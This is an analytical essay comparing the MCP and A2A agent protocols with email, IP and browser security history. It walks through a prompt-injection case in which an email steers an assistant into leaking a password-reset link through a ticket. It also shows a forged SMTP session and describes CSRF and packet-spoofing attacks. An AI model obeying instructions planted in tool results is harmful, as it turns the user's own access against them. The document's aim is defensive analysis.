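# AI agent protocols and the early internet's habit of trusting by default

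## How agent protocols work and where they extend trust

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, often several in a row without a person approving each one. Agent protocols are published rules for connecting agents to tools, data and other agents. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google released A2A in April 2025 to let agents find each other and delegate tasks.

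Any agent protocol has to define how much one program accepts from another without proof. The designers of email and the early web faced the same question, and they mostly accepted messages by default and added checks later. Agent protocols seem to repeat that history, but whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on what they do with each message and who wrote the message.

### From N×M connectors to N+M

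When Anthropic announced MCP, it complained that every new data source needed "its own custom implementation". *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, expresses the same problem as arithmetic. If N applications must each work with M tools and no standard exists, developers have to write a connector for every pair, or N×M in all. With a standard, each application and each tool needs one implementation of the protocol, or N+M in all. For ten applications and a hundred tools, the count falls from 1,000 to 110. Adding an eleventh application would take a hundred new connectors without the standard and one implementation with it. The standard saves nothing when there are two applications and two tools, and it adds slightly more work when there is only one application.

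According to the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, MCP takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, an earlier standard that meant makers of code editors didn't have to write separate support for every programming language.

Replacing custom connectors with a shared standard also changes who has to trust whom. A developer who writes a connector between one chat app and one ticket system knows both ends and can decide what passes between them. With a standard, developers get connections to tools they have never examined, including tools that strangers will publish next year, and nobody checks each pairing any more. Custom connectors were not necessarily safer, since each had its own bugs, and with a shared protocol one fix can reach everyone who uses it.

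### The parts of MCP

The host is the application that runs the model and its connections, such as a chat app or a code editor. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to a host, wherever the program runs. Inside the host, each server has its own client, a component that maintains the connection to that server. In the MCP architecture overview's example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for the server of the company Sentry and another for a server that handles local files.

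Servers offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as to query a database or send a message. Resources are data for the application to read, such as the contents of a file. Prompts are reusable templates that structure an interaction with the model. A server for a database might offer a query tool, the layout of the tables as a resource, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. Tools carry most of the risk because they let the model take actions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which sets the current rules for them, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the conversation. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

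Messages travel over one of two standard transports. With stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages one line at a time, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) sets out. A server started this way ordinarily runs with the user's permissions, so adding one amounts to installing software. With Streamable HTTP, the server is a web service, often run by someone else, that many clients can use at once.

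An MCP message means the same thing on either transport (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026), but the security setting differs a good deal. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a local server within the same trust boundary as the host, while a remote one needs the same login checks and access controls as any web application. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now houses the protocol, describes MCP's original setting as a single AI application talking to a local process, although the specification already allowed for remote services (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

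A2A connects agents to one another instead of to tools. A client agent first reads another agent's Agent Card, a JSON file that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. It then logs in as the card directs and sends a task over the web. The remote agent returns progress reports and a result, but the client can't see how it does the task. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP as the vertical link between an agent and its tools, and A2A as the horizontal link between peers.

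### One request, from inbox to ticket

Suppose a user's chat app is connected to two remote MCP servers, one for mail and one for a ticket system, and the user types, "Summarise my unread mail and file a ticket for anything urgent."

Before the user types anything, the host sends each server a `tools/list` request, and each server returns the names of its tools, a plain-language description of each, and the inputs each one expects. The host merges the lists and places them in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces output. The server's operator writes the descriptions, and nothing in the exchange proves that a tool does what its description claims or that the text only describes the tool. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations, which are optional labels about a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.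 The host must therefore decide which servers to trust. A server may also change its list after the user has reviewed it.

The model now processes the user's sentence and the tool list together and produces a structured request to call a tool, such as `list_unread`. The host treats this request as what the user wants. A careful host displays the call and waits for approval, as the rules recommend for sensitive operations.

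Next the host sends the mail server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. If the server requires a login, the message also carries an access token, a credential issued when the user logged in. The server can check that the token is valid, but the token doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular call. If the server requires no login, it accepts the call from anyone who can reach its address.

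The mail server fetches the messages and returns their text. Some of that text may come from strangers, since anyone who knows the user's address can send an email. MCP requires servers to sanitize what their tools return and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. These checks work well on structured data, where a client can confirm, for example, that a temperature field holds a number. But an email body can be any text, so one that contains instructions for the model would still pass this kind of check.

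The host then adds the messages to the context, alongside the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model writes its summary and calls `create_ticket` with a title and body it wrote itself. The mail server and the ticket server never communicate directly, but text from one has reached the other through the model. The ticket server has no proof that the ticket reflects the user's purpose rather than a sentence in somebody's email.

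Finally, the ticket server replies that the ticket exists, the host adds that reply to the context, and the model reports success. Unless the user opens the ticket system, the server's reply is their only evidence that the ticket exists.

### Authentication, authorization and prompt injection

Authentication is proving who is making a request, and authorization is deciding what that requester may do. Web servers can signal the difference with error codes. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization* (2026), a server that requires a login returns code 401 when a request lacks a valid token, and 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the action, such as writing a file with read-only permission. Both rely on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. MCP's documents cover both under the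 heading of authorization, which can confuse newcomers.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, one of the unread messages might end with a line telling any AI assistant to copy the latest password-reset link into the ticket, which outsiders can read. If the model complies, every login check still passes, because the host presents a valid token to each server and the user has permitted it to read mail and file tickets. The attacker can then take the link from the ticket without access to the mailbox. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into using authority that the outsider lacks. Stronger logins would not have prevented this theft, so prompt injection needs a separate fix, and that fix would not protect a server that lets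 in every caller.

It is difficult to make a language model ignore orders that arrive by email because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each new token of output can depend on everything in that sequence. A host can mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to give instructions in some parts precedence over text in others. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the same computation handles the text on both sides of them, so training produces only a tendency to follow this precedence. Better training can make the model follow it more often, but does not guarantee this for wordings that did not come up in training or testing.

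Databases had a similar problem, but they have a more reliable fix. In an SQL injection attack, an outsider types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and a careless program runs it. The standard remedy is to send the database a command with blanks for the outsider's text. The database works out the command's structure before filling the blanks, so nothing in them can become part of the command. Current language models have no equivalent step, and it is hard to see how to add one without making agents less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from acting on text in their context. A user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email wants the same behaviour that an attacker exploits. Designers can still restrict what an agent can do after it reads outside text, but the software around the model has to enforce the restriction.

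### Three claims to test

The comparison with the early internet rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that agent protocols trust inputs by default, meaning that a host accepts a message, sender or component unless something marks it as bad. By a convention common to internet standards, MUST states an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, and MAY marks something as optional. The Model Context Protocol's specification of November 2025 gives these words that force only when they appear in capitals. Its principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" is in lower case, so it lacks that force, and the specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. Still, the specification hardly recommends trust, since it tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code.

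Attacks would therefore be better evidence than wording, especially attacks that succeed even when everyone follows the rules. Lotfi and colleagues applied this test to A2A, counting a weakness only if it remained when every party followed all mandatory and recommended rules and turned on the optional safeguards. The claim would weaken if most known attacks required a faulty implementation, or if the main hosts, by default, prevented outside text from steering the model's actions.

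Another claim is that the designers deferred authentication. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced authorization but made it optional, and it was still optional in the July 2026 revision. Under the March revision, developers who include authorization on a web transport should follow the OAuth rules. Zhou and colleagues overstate this requirement when they describe the revision as making OAuth mandatory for remote connections. The protocol's current page on tools requires servers to have "proper access controls", which seems slightly inconsistent with making authorization optional.

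Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 3,233, or 40.55%, exposed their tools without authentication. That figure alone overstates the case that agent protocols trust by default, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. A public weather service doesn't need a login any more than a public web page does, and a local server started by the user's own application has no remote caller to identify. The claim would be better supported if a number of open servers gave access to private data or powerful tools, and evidence that such servers had required a login from the beginning would count against it.

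Testing the remaining claim, that adoption came before hardening, requires knowing when each protection came into use and how widely the protocol had spread by then. The first design principle in the 2024 specification was that servers should be "extremely easy to build", which hints at the priorities at the time. By July 2026, the main software libraries were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Automated builds can download the same library many times over, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Counts of live servers, and the dates on which large AI companies adopted the protocol, are harder to inflate.

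Security retrofits, added after a protocol is widely deployed, would support the claim, especially if existing servers are slow to adopt them. Protections added while the protocol was still small would count against it. A proven ability to force disruptive changes later would make this timing matter less. The July 2026 revision is mixed evidence of that ability. It removed the opening handshake and the sessions on which earlier versions relied, which a protocol with an immovable installed base could not easily do. But deprecated features are to remain for at least twelve months, and servers already running do not change when a new specification is published.

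## Email and IP: trusted senders and slow repairs, 1981–2026

Email's transfer protocol and the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets of data between networks, both let senders state their own address without proof. Engineers have been repairing both since the 1990s. A forged email now has a fair chance of failing a check at the receiving end, but many networks, perhaps most, still let forged packets out. This difference has less to do with engineering difficulty than with who paid for each repair and who benefited from it.

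### What a sender could claim

Mail servers hand messages to each other over the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, revised Postel's 1981 text of the same name and described three steps. The sending server gives the sender's address, names the recipients, and then transmits the message. A forger could type the following:

```
MAIL FROM:<manager@bank.example>
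RCPT TO:<jones@beta.example>
DATA
From: The Manager <manager@bank.example>
Subject: Your account

Please reply with your password.
.
```

The receiving server replies "250 OK" to each of the first two lines and again after the lone period that ends the message, then delivers the message to Jones. The forger needs no connection with the bank for any of these steps. Servers send reports of delivery errors to the MAIL FROM address. The From line that Jones will read is part of the message text, so the forger writes that too, and the two addresses need not match.

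In one of Postel's examples, Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown at another host. The receiving server refuses Green, who has no mailbox there, but accepts Smith's address without checking it. Access control was already a known idea in 1982. In another of Postel's examples, a server declines to list the members of "Executive-Washroom-List" and replies "Access Denied to You".

IP, a layer beneath email, has the same weakness. The sending computer fills in each packet's source and destination addresses, and a router ordinarily needs only the destination to forward the packet. Replies go to whoever holds the source address, so a forger can't easily conduct a two-way conversation, but some attacks don't need one. In a SYN flood, the attacker requests many connections from made-up addresses, and the target reserves resources for each while it waits for answers that never come. In a reflection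 attack, the attacker sends small queries to public servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers send their larger replies to the victim.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who, in April 2019, sent scans across the internet that appeared to come from the addresses of large US banks' websites. Security products blacklisted those addresses, so people who used the products could no longer reach their banks.

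### Closing relays and authenticating mail

Postel considered relaying an important feature of SMTP, because many hosts had no direct connection to one another. A server that passes on mail from anyone to anyone is an open relay, and in the 1990s spammers used open relays to send bulk mail at other people's expense. The fix was to configure servers to accept mail from strangers only if it is for the server's own users, and to send mail elsewhere only for people who log in or connect from the server's own network. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's standards, set out best practice for submitting mail this way in *Email Submission Operations* (Hutzler, 2007). Volunteers also compiled lists of open relays, and many receivers refused mail from any server on them. Owners of open relays then heard about the problem from their own users, whose messages bounced.

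Closing relays did not stop forgers who ran their own servers. Three further mechanisms target them, and all three rely on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) became an experimental specification in 2006 and a proposed standard in 2014. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiver looks up the list for the domain in MAIL FROM and checks whether the connecting server is on it. SPF can rely on that server's IP address because SMTP needs a two-way connection.

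Forwarding breaks this check. Suppose a graduate's old university address forwards to her personal mailbox. When the bank writes to her, its message passes SPF at the university. The university's server then sends the same message to her mailbox provider, with the bank's address still in MAIL FROM. The university isn't on the bank's list, so a genuine message fails. The 1982 specification provides for this kind of forwarding with reply code 251, which a server uses when it takes responsibility for passing a message on. The forwarder can substitute its own address in MAIL FROM, but SPF then verifies only the forwarder.

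DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which the IETF first published in 2007 and revised in 2011, attaches a digital signature instead. The sending server signs the body and selected header lines with a private key, and the receiver fetches the matching public key from the DNS. The signature doesn't depend on which server delivers the message, so it survives simple forwarding. The signature check fails if the signed text changes on the way, such as when a mailing list adds a footer.

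Neither SPF nor DKIM protects the From line by itself. A forger can register a domain, pass SPF and DKIM for it, and still put a bank's domain in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring that the domain in the From line match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to accept messages that fail as usual, treat them as suspicious, or reject them, and can request reports. The receiver still decides what to do, and the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026) describes the owner's setting as a "message handling preference".

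DMARC first appeared in 2015 as an informational document, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*. Work on an update began in earnest after 2019, and DMARC joined the IETF's standards track only in May 2026, almost 44 years after Postel's specification (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). Most existing DMARC records continue to work without changes.

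Measurements of adoption are patchy. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF settings, cites earlier scans of the million most popular websites, one of which found an SPF policy at 47% of the domains it examined and another at 54.1%. These figures don't measure how many receivers act on the policies. A careless owner can also list so many servers that the policy excludes hardly anyone. DKIM adoption is harder to measure because each domain stores its keys under names that an outsider has to guess.

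Much fraud would continue even with complete adoption. A swindler who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can pass all three checks, because they verify which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest.

### Filtering forged packets

*Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) set out the repair for IP, and the IETF adopted it as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38). An earlier version (Ferguson and Senie, 1998) was only informational. An internet provider knows which addresses its customer holds, so its router can check the source address of each packet the customer sends. If the customer holds the 256 addresses that begin with 204.69.207, the router forwards packets with one of those source addresses and drops the rest.

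The filter requires no cryptography and no change to anyone else's equipment. However, an attacker can still forge a neighbour's address within the range, and floods from genuine addresses still pass through. The filter also interferes with a few legitimate services. Mobile IP, for example, let a travelling computer keep its home address, so the filter would drop its packets, and an IETF working group had to devise a way to route them back through the home network.

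Ferguson and Senie decided against a more automatic method in Baker's *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (1995). Under that method, a router works out where it would send a reply to a packet's source address, and drops the packet if it arrived from a different direction. Internet traffic often takes one path out and another back, so the router would have discarded genuine packets. A later IETF document describes at least five ways to implement the filter, including looser versions of Baker's check.

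It is hard to establish how many networks filter out forged packets. Luckie and colleagues run the Spoofer project, based at the internet research group CAIDA. Volunteers install a program that sends forged packets, and the project's servers record which ones arrive. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks in their data let forged packets out. The share of networks that filtered had not measurably risen in a decade.

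*OSAVRoute* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests networks for outbound filtering without needing volunteers. Some networks contain misconfigured devices that forward packets to a new destination without changing the source address. An outsider can send a packet to such a device, and unless a filter stops it, the packet leaves the network with a source address that doesn't belong there. In March and April 2025, the researchers found no outbound filtering in 84.2% of 3,310 networks, compared with CAIDA's figure of about 20% for a recent year.

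They attribute most of this gap to who volunteers for CAIDA's tests. Members of MANRS, a voluntary initiative on routing security, made up 23.9% of the networks in CAIDA's data but only 4.3% of those in theirs. This is a convincing partial explanation, but their own sample may be biased in the opposite direction, because their method can only test networks that contain a misconfigured device. The true share probably lies between the two studies' estimates.

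*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in March, has the newest figures. In January 2026, the researchers combined several methods and found consistent outbound filtering in 11.0% of the IPv4 networks they tested and none in 85.8%. For IPv6, the newer form of internet address, they could measure outbound filtering only through software run by volunteers, and 80.5% of the networks measured this way filtered. They suggest that the difference may come from measurement coverage, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

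Evidence from actual traffic is less favourable to the networks than CAIDA's figure. *Martians Among Us* (2025) studies packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet. It cites an analysis that found 72% of the members of a large European exchange, where networks swap traffic, sent such packets.

Operators who intend to filter forged packets can also let them through by mistake. One national provider told the OSAVRoute researchers that it had filters at every boundary between its backbone and its city networks, but the researchers found 62 blocks of addresses from which forged packets escaped. For 36 of these, the provider's engineers had assumed that the router denied all traffic by default, when it allowed all traffic.

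### Who pays and who benefits

A network that filters outgoing packets must maintain the filters and risk dropping genuine traffic, yet its customers remain just as exposed to forged packets from other networks. Luckie and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, or in economic terms a negative externality, because networks that don't filter save money while others bear the harm from attacks. By contrast, a mail provider that checks signatures protects its own users, and a bank that publishes a DMARC policy makes itself harder to impersonate.

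Appeals to the common good have had little visible effect on filtering. Between February 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private notices to networks that had failed their test. Networks went on fixing the problem at the same rate after the notices stopped, so the notices had probably achieved nothing. Over about three years, the researchers saw repairs in 352 small blocks of addresses and no sign of repair in 4,480. The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities to address forged packets in their applications for network funding, but this had no observable effect either. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), one of the monthly lists it now publishes, shows six improved networks for the United States and Canada.

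MANRS may be an exception. In 2019, Luckie and colleagues found its members no more likely to filter than other networks. The March 2026 draft reports consistent outbound filtering at 37.5% of members and 10.1% of non-members. But networks that already filter may be more likely to join, and the draft doesn't claim that membership causes the difference.

Self-interest doesn't seem to be enough to make networks filter forged packets. Inbound filtering protects the network that installs it by dropping packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside. The payment card industry's security standard requires it, yet at least two thirds of the networks in Luckie and colleagues' data lacked it. In the January 2026 measurements, 66.6% of IPv4 networks had none and another 29.6% had it only in places. The benefit probably also has to be one that people notice. Users see spam every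 day, but network operators may not notice forged packets until someone uses them in an attack.

### Five conditions for a successful retrofit

These histories suggest that a retrofit is more likely to succeed when the party that adopts it benefits, partial adoption already helps, old systems keep working, few parties have to act, and someone can refuse those who do not comply. The repairs to email meet most of these conditions, and outbound filtering meets few.

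| Condition | Closing open relays | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Outbound packet filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter benefits | Yes: less abuse of its server, fewer bounced messages | Yes: receivers protect users, owners protect their names | Barely |
| Partial adoption helps | Yes | Yes, wherever both owner and receiver take part | Somewhat, but attackers can use unfiltered networks |
| Old systems keep working | Mostly | Mostly, apart from forwarding and mailing lists | Mostly, apart from some special routing arrangements |
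| Few parties must act | No | Partly: large providers serve many users | No |
| Someone can refuse | Yes, any receiver | Yes, any receiver | Rarely |

An operator can refuse traffic from a badly run network only if it can identify that network. A mail server knows the address of the server connecting to it and can turn it away. The victim of a packet flood sees only forged addresses, which don't reveal the networks that let the packets out. Luckie and colleagues say such networks are hard to hold liable partly because attacks are hard to trace. They also point out that outsiders could not audit a network's outbound filtering, though the method behind OSAVRoute now allows this for some networks. Refusal also has more effect when a large company does it, as the biggest mailbox providers did when they imposed authentication rules on bulk senders in 2024 and 2025.

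The number of parties to persuade isn't fixed either. In 2019 there were roughly 65,000 independently run networks, judging from the share that Luckie and colleagues had tested, and persuading each of them was hopeless. Luckie and colleagues argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for router manufacturers, of which there are far fewer, to turn filtering on by default. They had noticed that temporary networks at technical conferences often lacked filtering until someone complained, and lacked it again at the next meeting a few months later. Large buyers could push manufacturers to make filtering the default, though sellers may resist. Luckie and colleagues relate one anecdote in which cloud providers, many of which also sell protection against floods of traffic, had a filtering requirement removed from US government purchasing guidelines as "too hard to implement".

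Two other retrofits fit the pattern fairly well. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and for a long time their neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. With the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardized in 2012, the holder of an address block signs a statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict. Signing protects the holder's traffic, and rejecting false routes protects a network's customers, so both have a reason to adopt it. Partial adoption helps less than it might, because a network that rejects a false route may still send packets through a neighbour that accepted it. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) measures how networks forward packets towards addresses whose routes RPKI marks as invalid.

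DNSSEC, whose current form dates from 2005, adds signatures to DNS answers. The signatures help only if the domain owner signs and the user's system checks. DMARC also depends on both sides taking part, but its adopters were already dealing with large amounts of forged mail. Early adopters of DNSSEC have little incentive, because a mistake in the signatures can make a domain unreachable and most users never see the attack DNSSEC prevents.

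These five conditions were drawn from about five cases, so they fit those cases rather easily. Email meets most of the conditions and outbound filtering meets few, so comparing the two can't show which conditions matter most. But the poor record of inbound filtering suggests that benefiting the adopter is not enough for a retrofit to succeed. Web browsers, where a handful of companies could change the rules for every site, offer a different combination of conditions.

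### Did openness help these protocols spread?

One defence of the original designs is that they spread because they had so few requirements. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* argues that putting reliability before security was "reasonable and contributed to its wide adoption". In 1982 the internet linked a few military, university and corporate sites whose operators could recognize one another, and connections were slow and often failed. A server that accepted and relayed mail for anyone made delivery more likely. Anyone could also join without a certificate, a fee or an agreement with existing members.

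The fate of X.400, a rival email standard from the international telecommunications bodies, offers some support for this. Its 1988 version included security services, and it lost to SMTP almost everywhere outside a few specialized uses. But X.400 was also complicated and expensive to run, so its failure is weak evidence about authentication. SMTP's success also doesn't show that a version with some check on senders would have failed, since nobody tried one at the time.

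The argument also conflates accepting mail from strangers with accepting mail without evidence of which domain sent it. SPF and DKIM later separated the two. Anyone who registers a domain can publish an SPF list or a DKIM key without permission from existing mail operators, so email kept most of its openness after these checks arrived. The argument is even weaker for IP. Apart from special cases such as Mobile IP, honest users don't need to send packets under someone else's address, so filtering out such packets excludes no honest users.

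The best excuse for email's 1982 design is that the DNS didn't exist until 1983, so domain owners had nowhere to publish a list of servers or a key for everyone to look up. That excuse stopped applying long before the repairs came. Ferguson and Senie recount that the security researcher Bill Cheswick withdrew a chapter on flooding attacks from a book published in 1994, because administrators had no effective defence and he didn't want to encourage attackers. The internet was by then opening to the public, and BCP 38 was still six years away. MCP's designers, working in 2024, had the DNS, web certificates and OAuth to build on, so they don't have that excuse.

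## The same-origin policy: separating websites after the fact, 1995–2018

A browser can run pages from several strangers side by side on one person's computer, while a mail server handles strangers' messages one at a time. In the mid-1990s, browser makers added support for logins and programs in web pages before they had decided how to stop one site's pages from interfering with another's. They fixed the worst of this problem within months, far faster than anyone fixed email. But they had to leave some exceptions, which browser makers and websites were still dealing with more than twenty years later.

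### Cookies and scripts

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, doesn't link one request to the next, so a shop using HTTP alone can't match a payment to the basket the customer filled earlier. Cookies solve this problem. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) explains that the server sends the browser a small piece of text, which the browser returns with each later request to that server. After a user logs in, the site can recognise the browser by its cookie and doesn't need to ask for the password again.

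Netscape released JavaScript, a language for programs inside web pages, at the end of 1995 in a test version of its browser, Navigator 2.0. The finished browser followed in March 1996, according to Cybercultural's *1996*, and could also divide a page into frames that each held a different document.

Together, these features were dangerous. Suppose a user logs in to a webmail site and then opens a page from a malicious site. A script on that page loads the user's inbox in an invisible frame. The browser attaches the webmail cookie, so the server returns the real inbox. If the script can read that frame, it can send the user's mail to the attacker without needing the password.

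The holes people found in Navigator 2.0 were of this kind. *JavaScript*, a programmers' manual of the period, describes a script that opened the browser's list of stored files in an invisible frame to identify the pages the user had visited. A similar script could map the folders on the user's disk. Netscape patched many such holes in version 2.0.1, but people found new ones almost immediately. After some bad press, Netscape released version 2.0.2 with a general rule that a script could not read a window whose contents came from a different server. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 still lacked the rule when the manual was published.

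Netscape's own *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x* gives an account more favorable to the company. It dates the policy from Navigator 2.0, the version that introduced JavaScript, and describes the next two versions as "necessary coverage fixes". On either account, the policy reached full coverage only after people were already using the browser.

### Scheme, host and port

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) gave the rule its standard definition. Two ordinary web addresses have the same origin if and only if their scheme, host and port are identical. The scheme is the `http` or `https` at the front, the host is the full name of the server, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that server. If an address gives no port, the browser uses the default for the scheme, which is 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`.

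| Compared with `http://example.com/` | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for `http` |
| `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
| `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host |
| `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |

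The scheme matters because `http` pages travel unencrypted. Someone who controls the wireless network in a café can alter them, and if `http` and `https` shared an origin, an altered `http` page could read the same site's encrypted pages.

The definition does not always match who trusts whom. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts its students' pages under one host name and its grading system under another. The grading system is protected from the students' pages, but those pages share one origin and so are not protected from each other. Barth says the size of an origin is partly "a historical artifact".

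Browser makers also took some time to agree on the details. A Netscape guide last updated in 1999, which survives as Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, treats an address that includes port 80 as a different origin from one that omits it. It also lets a page shorten its own domain, so that `www.company.com` could pass as `company.com` and share data with pages there. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* attributes "myriad problems over the years" to this exception.

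### What browsers blocked and what they left open

*Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, says "there is no single same-origin policy" because the details differ from one browser feature to another. In general, a page may not read data from another origin, but it may send requests there and embed some of what comes back. For example, a script from one site can't read another site's pages or its server's replies to requests, but it can submit a form to that site. The script's page can also display the other site's images, apply its style sheets, show its pages in a frame, and run its scripts.

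Browser makers could hardly have blocked requests to other sites, because following a link to another site sends one. W3C points out that without this exception to the same-origin policy, each origin could link only to itself. Many pages also relied on images from other servers.

Even the narrower rule broke a few things. *JavaScript* gives as a drawback that a programmer could no longer post a debugging tool on one website for other developers to use on their own pages, because the tool couldn't read pages from other servers. Such scripts were rare, so most websites needed no changes.

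An embedded image is passive, but a script loaded from another server runs with all the powers of the page that loaded it. A shop that includes a stranger's script therefore trusts that stranger with everything on the page. Embedding can also accidentally let a page read some information from another site, such as the height and width of an image. Microsoft describes a more serious bug that browsers once had, which let a page load another site's private document as though it were a style sheet and then read parts of it.

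### Forged requests

The freedom to send requests led to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes the user's browser perform an action at another site. Zeller and Felten's *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2008) gives the example of a webmail site that sends a message whenever it receives a request containing a recipient, a subject and some text. The attacker puts an image on their own page, with that request as the image's address. When a logged-in user opens the page, the browser tries to fetch the image and attaches the user's webmail cookie to the request. The webmail server then sends the message in the user's name, even though the attacker can't read the server's reply.

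The cookie shows that the request came from the user's browser, but not that the user wanted it. Likewise, a valid access token sent to an MCP server doesn't show that the user wanted the request. Zeller and Felten list "Confused Deputy attacks" as another name for CSRF.

Zeller and Felten examined about ten popular websites and found serious flaws in four. At the bank ING Direct, a malicious page could open a new account in a logged-in customer's name, add the attacker as a payee, and transfer the customer's money. Encryption didn't help, because the customer's own browser sent the requests. The New York Times website revealed a reader's email address to any page the reader visited. They reported that flaw in September 2007 but couldn't confirm a repair until October 2008.

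A website can defend itself by putting a secret random value in each of its forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. This works only because browsers block reading across origins, so the attacker's page can't read the form and learn the value. Every site also has to implement the defence correctly, and in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) found that many did not. Even careful sites often left their login forms unprotected. An attacker could then log a victim in to the attacker's own PayPal account and wait for the victim to add a credit card to it.

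Barth and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a site checks the Referer header, the line in a request that gives the address of the page that caused it. They placed advertisements that made 283,945 browsers send requests to their servers. On unencrypted connections the header was often missing, probably because networks removed it for privacy, so a site that required it would have turned away a noticeable share of its users. On encrypted connections, strict checking would have worked for 99.9% of the users they observed. They proposed a header that would name only the origin of the requesting page, which reveals less about the user. Barth's 2011 standard defined such a header.

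### Injected scripts

Cross-site scripting (XSS) gets around the same-origin policy by running an attacker's script as part of a trusted site. For example, if a newspaper lets readers post comments, an attacker can post one that contains a script. Unless the newspaper filters it out, its server sends the script to every later reader as part of the page. Each reader's browser runs the script with the full authority of the newspaper's origin, so the script can read the reader's account details and send requests as the reader. It can also read the secret values that the newspaper's forms use to prevent forged requests, so an XSS flaw defeats that protection too.

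The browser applies the policy correctly. The newspaper's server mixed a stranger's text with its own, and nothing in the resulting page marks which parts came from whom. In prompt injection, a model likewise receives a stranger's text mixed with its user's instructions. The website has an easier problem, because it can remove scripts from comments by fairly exact rules.

### Four later repairs

Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), which browsers began to support around 2009, lets a server relax the ban on reading. The browser tells the server which origin the request comes from, and passes the response to the script only if the response permits that origin. Before a script sends something that an ordinary web form could not, such as a request to delete a file, the browser checks with the server whether it accepts such requests. Microsoft explains that browser makers couldn't withdraw the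 powers that old pages already used, so they left those unchanged and made new ones depend on the receiving site's consent.

Content Security Policy (CSP), which W3C developed in the early 2010s, mainly targets injected scripts. A site sends the browser a list of the sources its pages may load scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page unless the site allows them. Each site has to write its own list, and may first have to move its scripts into separate files. As with SPF records for email, a careless list can permit so much that it blocks very little.

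SameSite cookies, which Chrome first supported in 2016, protect against forged requests. A site marks its login cookie, and the browser leaves that cookie out of most or all requests that begin on another site, depending on the setting. A forged request therefore arrives without the user's login. A "site" is broader than an origin because it includes all the hosts under one registered domain.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a hardware flaw. Many processors guess which instructions will be needed and run them early, and wrong guesses leave traces from which a script could work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read. Browsers often kept pages from several sites in the same process (a running program with its own memory), so a malicious page could potentially recover another site's data without asking the browser for it. Later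 in 2018, Chrome responded by turning on site isolation by default on desktop computers. This put each site in a separate process, which left much less for such a script to find.

### Why the policy took hold

The original rule succeeded mainly because a few browser makers could enforce it on the user's own machine, and almost no websites had to change anything. It meets most of the conditions that the history of email suggests for a successful retrofit. A browser maker that adopted the rule protected its own users immediately, whatever its competitors did, and could improve its reputation.

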